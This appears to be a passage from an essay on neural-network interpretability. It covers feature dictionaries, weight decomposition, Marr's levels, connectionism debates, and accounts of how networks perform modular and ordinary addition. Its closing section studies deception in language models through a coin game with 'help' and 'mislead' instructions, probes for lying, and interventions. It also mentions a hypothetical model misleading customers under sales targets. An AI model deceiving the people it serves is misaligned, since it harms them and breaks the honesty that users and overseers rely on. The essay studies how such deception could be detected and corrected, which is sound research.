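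Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones. They test predictions from this result on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 elements had matches in dictionaries of every larger size they tried, up to 131,072 elements. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With a standard method that isn't designed to find sparse descriptions, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%.

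The theory also predicts that if a broad feature splits in a larger dictionary, it should return in an even larger one, alongside its narrower versions. Peng and colleagues found examples of this in features for geography, species and the beginnings of words. If this happens often, broad and narrow features could both be real, and splitting would be a sign that the dictionary was too small to hold both.

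This seriously challenges the idea that a network's features depend entirely on the size of the dictionary. But 70% of 4,000 is about 2,800 features, a small fraction of the largest dictionary, and the test provides little evidence about the rest. The theorem also assumes that activations are sums of separate features. The persistence of many elements supports that assumption, but other parts of the network may still work differently.

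### Dividing the weights

Another group of researchers thinks we should look for a network's parts in its weights rather than its activations, because the network uses its weights to compute the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each table of weights into a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the strength of the activations along one direction and produces an output of corresponding strength along another.

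*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a network can be divided into parts in many ways. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, x and y. We could say that one part copies x and another copies y. Or we could say that one part writes the average of x and y in both places, while the other adds half their difference to the first place and subtracts it from the second. Both descriptions are exact. If only one of the numbers is nonzero at a time, the first description needs one part for each input and the second needs two. If x and y are always equal or opposite, the second description is simpler. We can tell which description is better from the weights and the inputs together, but not from the weights alone.

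Bushnaq and colleagues apply this idea by looking for a set of parts where only a few are needed for any given input. They also require the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is wholly or partly removed. This second condition discourages needless splitting. If the method replaced one real part with a hundred narrow copies and marked only one as needed, leaving the others in place would make the result far too large.

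They applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights. When they gave the method eight times as much capacity, the number of parts it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas dictionaries trained on activations kept using more elements as they grew. This is some of the best evidence that a network can have a number of parts that the researcher doesn't choose. The researcher still chooses the conditions the parts must meet, and different conditions might give a different number.

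The parts didn't always match the divisions that the model's designers had made. Engineers divide a language model's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, into sections called heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of parts, spread across several heads, that made the model attend to the most recent words. Removing the interaction between the two parts destroyed this behaviour in all the heads that had shown it strongly or moderately.

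The description is far from exact, however. With all its parts in place, the divided model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the parts marked as needed for each input, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched hard enough, they found combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal ruined the output completely. They argue that perfect resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but the result shows that the parts marked as unneeded sometimes matter. They also admit that calling the parts the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy examples.

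Researchers had only recently extended the approach from toy networks to a small language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation this approach needs by looking only for the parts that handle a chosen set of inputs. In 2026 researchers still had no agreed list of parts for any large language model, but they had better evidence than before that they would find some of the same parts if they changed the method or starting point.

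### Real structure without a privileged division

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a list of the features a model truly uses. This is reasonable for the elements that change from run to run, but it doesn't follow that the structure they describe is imposed. A surveyor can map a field with axes that run north and east, or along and across a river, and the distances between the trees are the same either way. Similarly, if two dictionaries span the same plane with different directions, a realist can believe the plane is real without believing that either pair of directions is special.

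This does limit what she can claim. If a direction appears in only one run, she has little reason to say the network has a feature there, however clear its meaning seems. She has better reason to believe claims that hold in every dictionary, for example that a certain region of activation space carries information about dates, or that removing this region makes the model worse at answering questions about dates.

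Changing the dictionary sometimes also changes what we would expect the network to do. For the network that stores colours and shapes, the six-element and nine-element dictionaries both describe the activations perfectly, but they suggest different ideas about how the network uses them. Suppose a researcher changes "blue" to "red" in the activations for a blue triangle and leaves everything else alone. If the network then names the colour as red and the shape as a triangle, it handles colour and shape separately, as the six-element dictionary suggests. But the network might also have learned that a red triangle is a warning sign, and respond to it differently from any other red thing or triangle. To explain that response, the researcher would need "red triangle" as well as "red" and "triangle".

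## When two accounts of one network disagree, are they at different levels?

One researcher may conclude that a network adds by carrying digits, and another that it adds by rotating points around a circle. If their descriptions are at different levels, both can be right, just as a cash register both adds numbers and turns wheels. If they describe the same process at the same level, at least one is wrong. Psychologists argued about how to tell these cases apart in the 1980s, when some began to explain memory and language with neural networks, an approach called connectionism.

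### Networks and theories of memory

In McClelland and Rumelhart's network model of memory, each memory is a pattern of activation across many units, and each unit takes part in many memories. Traditional models gave each item its own place. John Morton's 1969 model of word recognition, for instance, has a separate detector, called a logogen, for each word. The logogen gathers evidence that its word is present. Broadbent accepted that brains probably spread memories over many cells, but he thought this was a fact about implementation, so psychological experiments had no bearing on it.

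Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level. They report that he placed psychological theories at the computational level, but McClamrock says he placed them at the algorithmic level.

Psychologists usually measure how long a computation takes, which problems are hard, and how performance declines under noise. A computational theory leaves these out. Morton's model and the network both addressed such questions, so Rumelhart and McClelland put both at the algorithmic level.

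Broadbent also argued that a system that stores each memory in a separate place can compute anything a distributed one can. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that two methods of sorting a list can give the same result but differ greatly in speed. For example, sorting ten names by trying every possible order may take 3.6 million attempts, while repeatedly picking out the alphabetically first name remaining takes only 45 comparisons. A psychologist who wants to know how people sort names can't treat these methods as equivalent.

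Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues had a different objection. A compiler translates a program written in a high-level language such as Pascal into assembly language. If traditional theories are like the Pascal version and networks like the assembly version, it seems simpler to work in Pascal. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two versions are certain to match only because the compiler made one from the other. Someone who writes directly in assembly language can produce programs that no Pascal program would compile into. Nobody compiled the brain from a higher-level theory, so there may be no such theory that matches it exactly.

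Rumelhart and McClelland preferred a comparison with physics that Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, had suggested. Newton's mechanics and quantum field theory give the same predictions over much of their range, and Newton's is often much easier to use. Where the two differ, physicists rely on the quantum theory, which also explains when Newton's will fail. Rumelhart and McClelland thought Morton's model might be related to theirs in the same way.

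Rumelhart and McClelland gave an example of where it might fail. People recognise a word more easily if they have recently seen or heard it, but the benefit depends partly on whether the word appeared in the same form, such as speech or print. To explain this, a supporter of Morton's model can add a separate logogen for each form. They asked whether a word would have one logogen, or three, or perhaps two and a half. In their network, the patterns for the spoken and printed word can overlap to any degree, so nobody has to choose a number.

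### Implementation or approximation?

Three years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* defended the traditional view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. They counted a level as cognitive if its states represent something about the world. Connectionists usually specified what their units represented, so by this test their networks were theories of cognition and did compete with traditional theories.

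Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the networks lost this competition. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, have reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists had no good explanation for it.

Connectionists could instead present networks as the machinery that carries out symbolic procedures, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to that. They compared this machinery to the circuits of the VAX, a computer of the time. Those circuits also form a network of units with thresholds that spread excitation to one another, but the VAX processes its representations in the same way as a conventional computer. On this view, however, we couldn't tell from a network which procedures the mind uses. Chemical reactions in neurons also implement cognition, but knowing them doesn't by itself tell us how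 people reason.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, defended a view between these two. He placed connectionist models at a level below symbols but above neurons, and held that symbolic descriptions approximate what happens there. One of his examples is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit. According to Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, so if the resistance rises while the current stays the same, the voltage must rise too. The network has many units that each stand for a permitted combination of changes, such as "resistance up, current the same, voltage up", but it doesn't store the law itself as a rule.

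Given unlimited time and a well-posed question, the network always gives the answer that the laws of the circuit require. Groups of its units settle on parts of the solution in nearly the same order as a symbolic program would derive them. But with too little time, the network may get the answer wrong. Given contradictory facts, it satisfies as many constraints as possible, and it "can violate Ohm's Law if it has to". Ohm's Law describes what the network does in ideal conditions, and we need the lower-level account to predict what it does in other conditions.

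Smolensky thought a symbolic account describes fairly precisely what a beginner does when recalling a rule in words and following it step by step, but only roughly what an expert does when seeing the answer at once. So how exact a higher-level account is may depend on how a person solves a problem, even when the person and the problem are the same.

### When a lower-level account is a rival

This dispute suggests a test. If the lower-level account explains why the higher-level one succeeds and never contradicts its predictions, the two differ only in how much detail they include. If the lower-level account corrects the higher-level one, they are rivals, at least about the cases where they disagree.

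The test needs some care, because a lower-level account can always predict some failures that a higher-level one leaves out. If a wheel in a cash register sticks, only someone who knows about the wheel can predict the wrong totals. That doesn't refute the claim that the register works in decimal, because the claim was about a working register. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued similarly that a mind's behaviour always results from both the symbolic procedure and the material that carries it out, so a symbolic theorist can attribute some irregularities to the material.

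That reply is reasonable if the theorist has said in advance which conditions the theory covers. Otherwise he can dismiss any failed prediction as a fault in the machinery. Errors that appear only when a calculator's battery is low don't count against the claim that it carries digits, but errors that appear whenever a sum needs three carries in a row do, because the claim was about carrying.

A correction may also refute one higher-level description without ruling out others at that level. Suppose someone says that a machine adds, and a mechanic points out that it has only two number wheels, so 99 + 1 gives 0. The first description was wrong, but "it adds and drops the hundreds" is right, and it doesn't mention wheels. Rumelhart and McClelland made a stronger claim about logogens, that no theory at that level could describe the process exactly, however carefully revised.

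Two accounts can also predict the same answer in every case but differ on the steps that lead to it, and then we have to test them by looking inside the system or intervening on it.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition, in which the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, is a good case for the test. Clocks work this way with 12, so four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that had learned modular addition from examples. They found that it placed the numbers around a circle and added them by adding their angles.

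On a circle of 12 numbers, neighbours are 30 degrees apart. If 0 is at 0 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees and 4 is at 120. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. A network can do this without measuring any angles, because it can store each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. For angles u and v,

cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v,

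sin(u + v) = sin u × cos v + cos u × sin v.

The coordinates of 10 are (0.5, −0.87) and those of 4 are (−0.5, 0.87). The formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which are the coordinates of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by how close it is to this point on the circle, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 each get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

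This gets harder with more numbers. If there are 59, neighbours are only about 6 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.99. The network therefore uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a circle where each number is 17 places further round than the one before, the same wrong answer is about 104 degrees from the right one and scores −0.24. When the network adds the scores from all the circles, the right answer's total is clearly the highest. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight of these arrangements in the networks they studied.

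### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and described a second one, the pizza. The pizza also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs, which usually lies inside the circle. The inputs 1 and 1 are both at 30 degrees, and so is their midpoint. The inputs 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is halfway from the centre to the edge, again at 30 degrees. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, and each other total has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it.

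The method breaks down for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The centre is on every line, so it gives no information about the answer. Near the centre, the lines are close together and the method is weak. If the inputs are a and b, with angles u and v, and w is the angle of a possible answer, the two procedures give it these scores:

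clock: cos(u + v − w),

pizza: |cos((u − v)/2)| × cos(u + v − w).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For four sums that all equal 2 on a 12-hour clock, the right answer gets these scores:

| Sum | Angle between the inputs | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
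| 10 + 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

The procedures also need different operations. The clock multiplies the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which a transformer can do in its attention layers. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can compute the absolute value of x by adding its outputs for x and −x.

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention in one so that it couldn't multiply the inputs, and let the other learn how to use attention. When they reduced the first network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, as expected if it used the pizza procedure. The second network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the first network was right 91% of the time and the second 100%. Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are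 exactly opposite on a circle, but the first network was still more likely to get nearly opposite pairs wrong.

They also calculated how the scores would respond to a small change in each input's position. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so in a pizza network a change to either should have the same effect. In a clock network, the effect of moving one input depends on where the other is. The two effects had an average similarity of 99% in the first network and 33% in the second. On each of the first network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, while the clock formula accounted for 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable fit and treated the remaining variation as noise, but the pizza formula showed that it followed a pattern.

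Clock and pizza meet the test for rivals as accounts of how a network handles a particular circle, because they differ on which sums are hard and on what the network calculates on the way to the answer. But they need not compete as accounts of the whole network, because Zhong and colleagues found that some networks run several procedures side by side. Small changes to a network's width or to the strength of its attention could also switch it from one procedure to the other, so we can't infer how a network adds from how a very similar one does.

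### One algorithm described more abstractly?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem gives a way to add on a 12-hour clock. Since 12 is 3 times 4, a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For 10 + 4, the remainders after division by 3 are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders after division by 4 are 2 and 0, which also add up to 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. A network could do this with one unit that raises the score of every number on the first list and another that does the same for the second. The score of the right answer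 would go up twice, and every other score at most once.

This doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network instead uses looser groups of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. A unit is active when the answer belongs to its group, and most active when the answer is near the middle. Across the different circles, the active units' groups overlap most at the right answer. A network that works this way needs only a few circles, and the number grows roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size.

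Their main evidence comes from replacing units with simple formulas. They fitted waves to the input of each unit in many networks, including clock and pizza networks, and the answers usually stayed correct when these formulas replaced the real values. The number of circles grew about as slowly as they predicted, for both prime and non-prime clocks. When they trained networks on a clock of 66 numbers, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use circles that sort numbers by exact remainders.

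A network could add correctly without fitting the template, for example by memorising all 3,481 sums for a clock of 59, so the template is more than another name for modular addition. But it doesn't explain why networks with one hidden layer and no learned positions for the numbers use about half as many circles as there are numbers, while those with another layer or learned positions use far fewer. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

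The template doesn't imply that 10 + 4 is harder than 1 + 1, or that the two are equally easy. So it is compatible with both the clock and the pizza, even though they conflict with each other. Similarly, "she took the train to work" is compatible with two conflicting reports about which line she took.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It hypothesizes that networks of several designs all turn two points on circles into one point on a circle, but through different intermediate representations. On this account, the clock and the pizza differ only in those intermediate representations. The description they share also covers more than the function they compute, because it specifies how they represent the numbers at the start and at the end.

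The two groups of researchers do seem to disagree on one point of fact. In the clock account, attention combines the angles before the next layer receives them, so a unit in that layer should get the same input for 1 + 1 as for 10 + 4. But McCracken and colleagues found that in clock networks too, the input to such a unit is close to the sum of two separate waves, one for each number, which looks more like the pizza account. If both waves peak at 0, the unit receives 0.87 + 0.87 = 1.73 for 1 + 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for 10 + 4.

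If this finding is right, the clock account is wrong about that step, even if it predicts the final scores well. The network could still do equally well on opposite pairs, because units whose two waves peak at different places are weak on different pairs and can compensate for each other. The disagreement is about what the units in one layer receive, so a more abstract description can't settle it.

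### What makes two procedures the same?

Whether the clock and the pizza are "the same algorithm" depends on how closely two procedures must match to count as the same. If they only need to give the same answers, then rotating points and looking up memorised sums are the same algorithm, and so are the methods of Chomsky's three children who add 7 and 6. That definition is too coarse to be useful at the algorithmic level. If procedures must match in every detail, hardly any two systems share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, which explores a network of places by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all their neighbours, and so on. Programmers can store the list of places still to visit in different ways, but they call all these versions breadth-first search.

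Sun and Toneva's score for comparing networks, which separated sorting from counting, uses a definition between these extremes. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They found that attempts to define sameness without choosing a level of abstraction led to absurd results, so they distinguish an algorithm from an interpretation, and an interpretation always depends on that choice.

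We can extend their definition to accounts that aren't equivalent. If every network that fits one account also fits another, but not the reverse, the accounts differ in grain, and the first is more detailed. For example, the pizza account of a network that follows McCracken and colleagues' template is more detailed than the template. If no network could fit both accounts in the same part and for the same inputs, the accounts conflict. If some networks fit both and others fit only one or the other, as with "it uses circles" and "it has two layers", the accounts overlap, and we have to check each separately.

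This makes sameness relative to a level, but it doesn't establish pragmatism about levels. As with Simon's building, the researcher chooses how much detail to record, but not whether her description is right. A realist only has to accept that "How many algorithms are there here?" has no single answer until someone says how finely to count.

The coarser account also has to rule something out. With flexible enough alignment maps, a researcher can match nearly any algorithm to any network, and a vague enough template would fit every network without a map. Two people who disagree can always find a description they share, such as "it processes numbers", but that settles their dispute only if neither meant to claim anything more.

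### How language models add

Researchers have also given competing accounts of how large language models add. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the total, the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95.

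Neither path needs to find the answer alone. If the rough path narrows the total to between 88 and 96, and the other path determines that it ends in 5, the total must be 95. Yet when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

If the model's description is about how it produced that answer, it conflicts with the two-path account. The two methods usually give the same totals, but they would respond differently to some interventions. Suppose a researcher could make the part that handles last digits treat 59 as if it ended in 0, and leave everything else alone. A system that carries digits would add 6 and 0, carry nothing, and answer 86. The two-path system would still estimate a total between 88 and 96, so it would answer 96, and describing either system in more or less detail would not make these predictions agree.

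The description may still be true of a different process. If someone asks the model to write out each step, it can write "carry 1" and then use those words when it works out the tens. Smolensky expected networks that could process language to follow rules in this way, while using other methods for immediate answers. The carrying account could then be right about the written calculation but wrong about the immediate answer. A traditional theorist would not need to find the rule for carrying stored inside the model, since the theories that Fodor and Pylyshyn defend require explicit symbols but not explicit rules. The carrying account does require some state that holds the carry and affects the tens.

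Two other studies looked at language models with public weights. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) explain addition and other arithmetic by a "bag of heuristics". They found units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. They report that the units' combined effect explains most of the models' accuracy, and that the units don't have to work in any particular order.

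Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that circles while moving steadily in one direction. Some of its circles repeat every 10 numbers and others every 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by a version of the clock procedure, which turns the two inputs' positions on the helix into the position of their sum.

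The words "heuristics" and "trigonometry" make these accounts sound further apart than they are. Suppose a unit's input is a wave that repeats every 10 numbers and peaks at totals ending in 5. The input is 1 for a total of 95, and 0.81 for 94 or 96. If the unit is active only when its input is above 0.9, it is active only for totals ending in 5, and we could call it a heuristic for those totals. Another unit's input might be a wave that repeats every 100 numbers and peaks at 92. If that unit needs an input above 0.96, then among totals below 100 it is active only from 88 to 96. These two units would do the jobs of the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each uses only a wave and a threshold.

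A wave description and a pattern description can both be true of the same units, since the first specifies what goes into a unit and the second specifies which inputs make it active. The two-path account can likewise be a coarser description of either. The claim that the models add "without algorithms" depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined, because units that add support to groups of possible answers in no particular order are close to what McCracken and colleagues call an algorithm.

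The accounts still conflict, because they predict different errors that a researcher could look for. If a model rotates positions on a helix, it should reach the same representation of 95 from 36 + 59 and from 47 + 48, and both sums should be about equally easy. If it relies on a loose collection of patterns, the two sums may activate different units, and the model may do badly on sums that few patterns cover. If it instead averages positions, as the pizza algorithm does, sums such as 32 + 47 should be harder, because digits that differ by 5 are opposite each other on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, though other circles may make up for this.

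These are also studies of different models, so their results don't have to agree. Evidence that one model uses a clock isn't evidence against a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may add in yet another way. Sun and Toneva's score could help compare models' methods. They also tested it on language models choosing which of two people in a sentence received something. Earlier studies had found that models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them.

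They conclude that a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply her findings on this task to one with 2.8 billion. They also found that some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, but could only guess why. If two models that do addition scored as high as two Pythia models, evidence about one would also be evidence about the other, and conflicting accounts of them couldn't both be right. If they scored near zero, the accounts might differ because the models work differently.

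## How should a researcher choose the level at which to explain an AI system?

We can describe a language model's method of addition as two parallel estimates, as waves and thresholds, or as billions of multiplications, and more than one of these descriptions may be correct. A researcher has time to work out only some of them. Since 2020 several groups have recommended Marr's levels for organising her questions, but they apply the levels to different things and disagree about which methods belong at which level.

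### Marr's levels in AI research

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels mainly to how a system learns. One of its examples is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose the actions that bring the most reward. At the algorithmic level, it uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward each action will lead to.

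Suppose a program estimates that moving left is worth 5. It moves left, gains 1 point, and reaches a position where the best action has an estimate of 6. If it discounts later reward by 10%, the move looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If it adjusts its estimate halfway towards each new result, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.7. Another method, SARSA, uses the action the program actually takes next, even if it isn't the best one. If that action has an estimate of 4, the move looks worth 4.6, and the estimate falls from 5 to 4.8. The two methods are different algorithms for the same goal. Hamrick and Mohamed place the neural network that computes the estimates and the memory that stores past moves at the implementational level.

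They think the levels can clarify arguments. Critics have complained that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is when it plays Breakout. The complaint could be that its goal is wrong, since it learns to score points and not to recognise objects, or that its network is badly suited to representing separate objects. A defender who answers one of these complaints may leave the other unanswered.

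The same network can also be at different levels, depending on which system we are explaining. It is part of the implementation of DQN, but if we study only the program's visual system, the network is the algorithm and the computer chips are the implementation. This doesn't make the levels arbitrary, just as the floors of a house aren't arbitrary because the second is above the first and below the third.

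Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, object that this approach tells us about the learning process, not about what the network has learned. They think Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network until someone has interpreted it. Until then, we can only say that its activations are the representations and its arithmetic is the algorithm, which is true of every network. They therefore divide Marr's middle level into two tasks. Semantic interpretation identifies what the network represents, and algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations it performs on those representations.

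This seems right about the middle level, but a researcher can sometimes form a useful idea of the algorithm from behaviour alone. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe models that take both images and text. When a picture contains several objects, these models sometimes combine their features wrongly, much as a person who glances at a red square and a blue circle may remember a red circle. The errors are more common when the objects share more features. This suggests that the models represent colour and shape separately and process several objects at once, though that is still an interpretation.

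*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) adds a fourth level between algorithm and implementation for "primitives", the basic operations and representations from which the algorithm is built. The paper's main example is how a language model completes "The capital of France is". At the computational level, the model receives a subject (France) and a relation (capital) and has to supply the missing attribute (Paris).

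One possible algorithm adds points to everything associated with the subject and everything associated with the relation, then picks the highest total. Suppose "France" adds 2 points each to Paris, the euro and Europe, while "capital" adds 1 point each to Paris, London and Rome. Paris has the highest total, with 3 points. The primitive might be a memory made of pairs. One half of each pair detects a pattern, such as "France", and the other half adds the associated information. At the implementational level, these pairs could be stored in the layers that process each word position separately.

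Vilas and colleagues want researchers to explain a model at all four levels because finding where it stores a fact doesn't explain how it uses that fact. They cite work by Peter Hase and others, who found that locating a fact in a model didn't reliably show where to edit it. With a complete account of the steps between question and answer, researchers might have predicted which edits would work.

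### Sorting the methods

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also recommend Marr's levels and sort many methods from neuroscience and AI under them. They put studies of behaviour at the computational level, probes and sparse autoencoders at the algorithmic level, and experiments that change parts of a network at the implementational level. Other researchers sort the same methods differently.

| | Behavioural tests | Probes of activations | Interventions on circuits |
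|---|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and Mohamed | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed |
| Davies and Khakzar | Separate from the study of internal processes | Algorithmic (representations) | Algorithmic (operations) |
| Vilas and colleagues | Computational | Implementational, when used to locate information | Implementational, but can test an algorithm |
| He and colleagues | Mainly computational | Algorithmic | Implementational |
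| Ku and colleagues | Computational and algorithmic | Implementational | Implementational |

The disagreement extends to the study of brains. Neuroscientists read information from patterns of activity in brain scans using a technique that works much like a probe. Ku and colleagues list this technique under the implementational level, presumably because it studies activity in physical tissue, but He and colleagues discuss it under the algorithmic level because it shows what a brain area represents.

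The table sorts methods, so it does not show that a network has no levels. One method can answer several questions. For example, in the small network that compares two pairs of objects, a researcher can replace the activations of the last two units in the first hidden layer. If she only wants to know whether those units matter, she learns something about the implementation, but if she has used the three-gate algorithm to predict the network's new answer, the same experiment tests the algorithm.

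He and colleagues give a harder case, in which people assign the same facts about a network to different levels. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and others showed image-recognition networks pictures with mismatched shapes and textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The networks relied more on texture, while people rely more on shape. We could say that people and networks share the goal of recognising objects but use different algorithms. We could also say that the networks compute a different function, recognising objects by their texture. He and colleagues think researchers may be justified in choosing either description.

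Both descriptions predict that the network will call the picture an elephant, so researchers can't choose between them by experimenting on the network. To that extent, a pragmatist is right that investigators decide where to draw the line between levels. But if the computational level is supposed to cover what a system really computes, as Marr wanted, researchers have a reason to prefer the second description. The first, "recognising objects", is what the engineers hoped the network would do. It gives the wrong answer for the elephant-skinned cat, and a description that gets a function's outputs wrong isn't a good idealisation of that function. An engineer who wants to repair the network may still find the first description more useful, because it states what the network is meant to do.

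Ku and colleagues add that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In another paper, He and colleagues suggest that this is because an algorithm for biological neurons clearly leaves out a lot of chemical detail, whereas artificial units are so simple that there is little to leave out. Many of the methods in the table therefore work with the same activations, whichever level their users have in mind. Vilas and colleagues add that a researcher who switches from single units to circuits may still be describing only the implementation.

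### What a lie looks like at each level

He and colleagues use deception to show how the questions differ across levels. At the computational level, they ask what counts as lying and what determines whether a model will lie. At the algorithmic level, they ask how the model represents the truth and its own intention, and how these combine to produce an answer. At the implementational level, they ask which parts of the network carry out these steps, and whether they are concentrated in a few places or spread throughout.

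A simple game illustrates these questions. Someone holds a coin in their left or right hand, and a model is told which. The model has to tell another player where to look, and it is instructed either to help the player or to mislead him.

| Coin | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Help | Left |
| Right | Help | Right |
| Left | Mislead | Right |
| Right | Mislead | Left |

The model might give a false answer because it misread the position of the coin. Before calling the answer a lie, a researcher has to check that the model answers correctly when told to help, and that its false answers depend on the instruction. She also has to decide whether misleading someone in a game counts as lying, since the player may expect it. If another researcher counts only cases in which the listener has a right to the truth, the two will be studying different sets of answers, and their figures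 for how often the model lies could differ without either having made a mistake.

He and his colleagues would vary the wording of the instructions, the training data and the model's design, and use the results to predict when the model will deceive. This can prevent some lies. If the model misleads customers only when its instructions mention a sales target, a company can stop the deception by removing the target, without knowing anything about the network's internal states.

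Asking the model whether it would lie is a poor test. Ku and colleagues describe a related problem with GPT-4, a 2023 model. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, it warned against stereotypes. But when asked to match names with words, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding and "Ben" with management and salary. Indirect tests can reveal associations that direct questions miss, but they cover only the situations someone thought to test.

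Different mechanisms could produce the answers in the table for the coin game. The model might store the position of the coin and the aim of the move separately, and name the other hand if the aim is to mislead. Or it might have learned four separate responses, one for each row. To test the first idea, a researcher could run the model with the coin on the left and the instruction to help, then replace only the state that is supposed to represent the aim with the corresponding state from a run with the instruction to mislead. If the first idea is right, the answer should change from "left" to "right". If no simple swap does this, she has little reason to think that the model stores the aim separately.

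A probe alone can't settle the matter. A probe trained to detect the coin's position could work perfectly, but both procedures need that information. A probe for lying can also learn the wrong thing. If the coin is on the left in every example, every lie is "right" and every honest answer is "left", so the probe may only detect which word the model is about to output. With equal numbers of all four rows, this shortcut would be correct only half the time.

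A researcher who knows the procedure can predict more than one who has only the table. If the model has a general state for "mislead", that state should also work in a game with three boxes, or when the model describes a used car. Changing it to "help" should make the model honest in all these cases. He and colleagues point out that a model might instead use several procedures for different kinds of deception. "Deception" would then be, like jade, a single name for things that don't behave alike, and a detector built for one kind might miss another. The procedure also doesn't explain why the model sets out to mislead someone when nobody has told it to.

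Suppose the researcher works at the implementational level, finds the units that store the coin's position and switches them off. The model now answers at random, so when told to mislead the player, it gives a false answer half the time instead of every time. But when told to help, its accuracy also falls from 100% to 50%. It misleads less often because it has lost the coin's position, not because it has become more honest. Changing the units that store the aim would be a better repair, but she would know this only because she had an account of the model's procedure.

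Switching off a part can also hide its importance. He and colleagues mention that other parts of a network sometimes make up for the missing one, so unchanged answers are weak evidence that the part was irrelevant. Davies and Khakzar add that switching off randomly chosen circuits sometimes has much the same effect as switching off the ones a researcher has identified. Similarly, neuroscientists have found areas of the prefrontal cortex that are active when someone deceives, but they still debate whether those areas cause the deception.

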